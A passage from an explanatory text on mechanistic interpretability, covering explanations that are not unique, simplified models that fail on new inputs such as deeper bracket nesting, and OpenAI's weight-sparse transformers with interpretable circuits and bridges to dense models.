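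More demanding tests can help narrow down the possible explanations. In one example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), adding interventions on single components was enough to leave only one explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, asks researchers to state their assumptions, such as that patching does not activate a normally inactive pathway. Méloux and colleagues add that an explanation need not be unique if the goal is only to predict or control a model. Uniqueness matters more when researchers claim that two models use the same algorithm, because the apparent match might depend on which of several explanations they happened to choose.

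### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Even an explanation that fits a model very well may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of balanced brackets and on code. They simplified the models' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but less closely on new ones, such as more deeply nested brackets.

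For example, suppose the training data contains brackets nested up to ten deep. A simplified version of the model that treats every depth of ten or more the same would make no mistakes on this data, but it would go wrong at depth eleven. If the original model tracked the extra level, the simplified version would be a poor guide to how the original generalises. Lieberum and colleagues' explanation of Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads had a similar problem when the answer letters changed.

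Researchers can test explanations on unfamiliar inputs. Induction heads have passed one such test, since they still follow the rule on random tokens, which are very different from ordinary text. However, this result supports the account of literal copying more than the looser rule. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers can also find a substantially different circuit when they replace their examples with equivalent ones, and it develops guarantees that a circuit will remain stable under limited changes of this kind.

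### Weight-sparse models and bridges

Some researchers train models to have simpler circuits from the start. For the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest values in each weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Sparsity gives each neuron few connections and makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

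The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could keep the loss at 0.15 with the rest of the model fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

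The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another indicates whether they are single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into the position where the code gives its initial value. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with that copy and retrieves the value. The circuit works much like induction and also uses K-composition, although this model was trained under very different constraints.

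A third circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list too early. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models use a similar method, although their mistake could have another cause.

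The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a given total number of weights, more zeros make the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models of this kind to match the most capable dense ones. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

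A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one. This was not true of the dense model Pythia 70M.

To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before each attention and MLP layer, one map translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Training rewards accurate translation and predictions that stay close to the dense model's when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

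The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the quotation mark signal from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a signal so that a line ending in "return True" would look like one containing "while True", which needs a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

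These preliminary results show that features from a simple circuit can correspond to something a dense model uses. Each test changed only one feature, so the tests do not show that the whole circuit matches. The bridges also cannot show that separately trained models converge on the same algorithm, because the sparse model's training pushes it to match the dense one.
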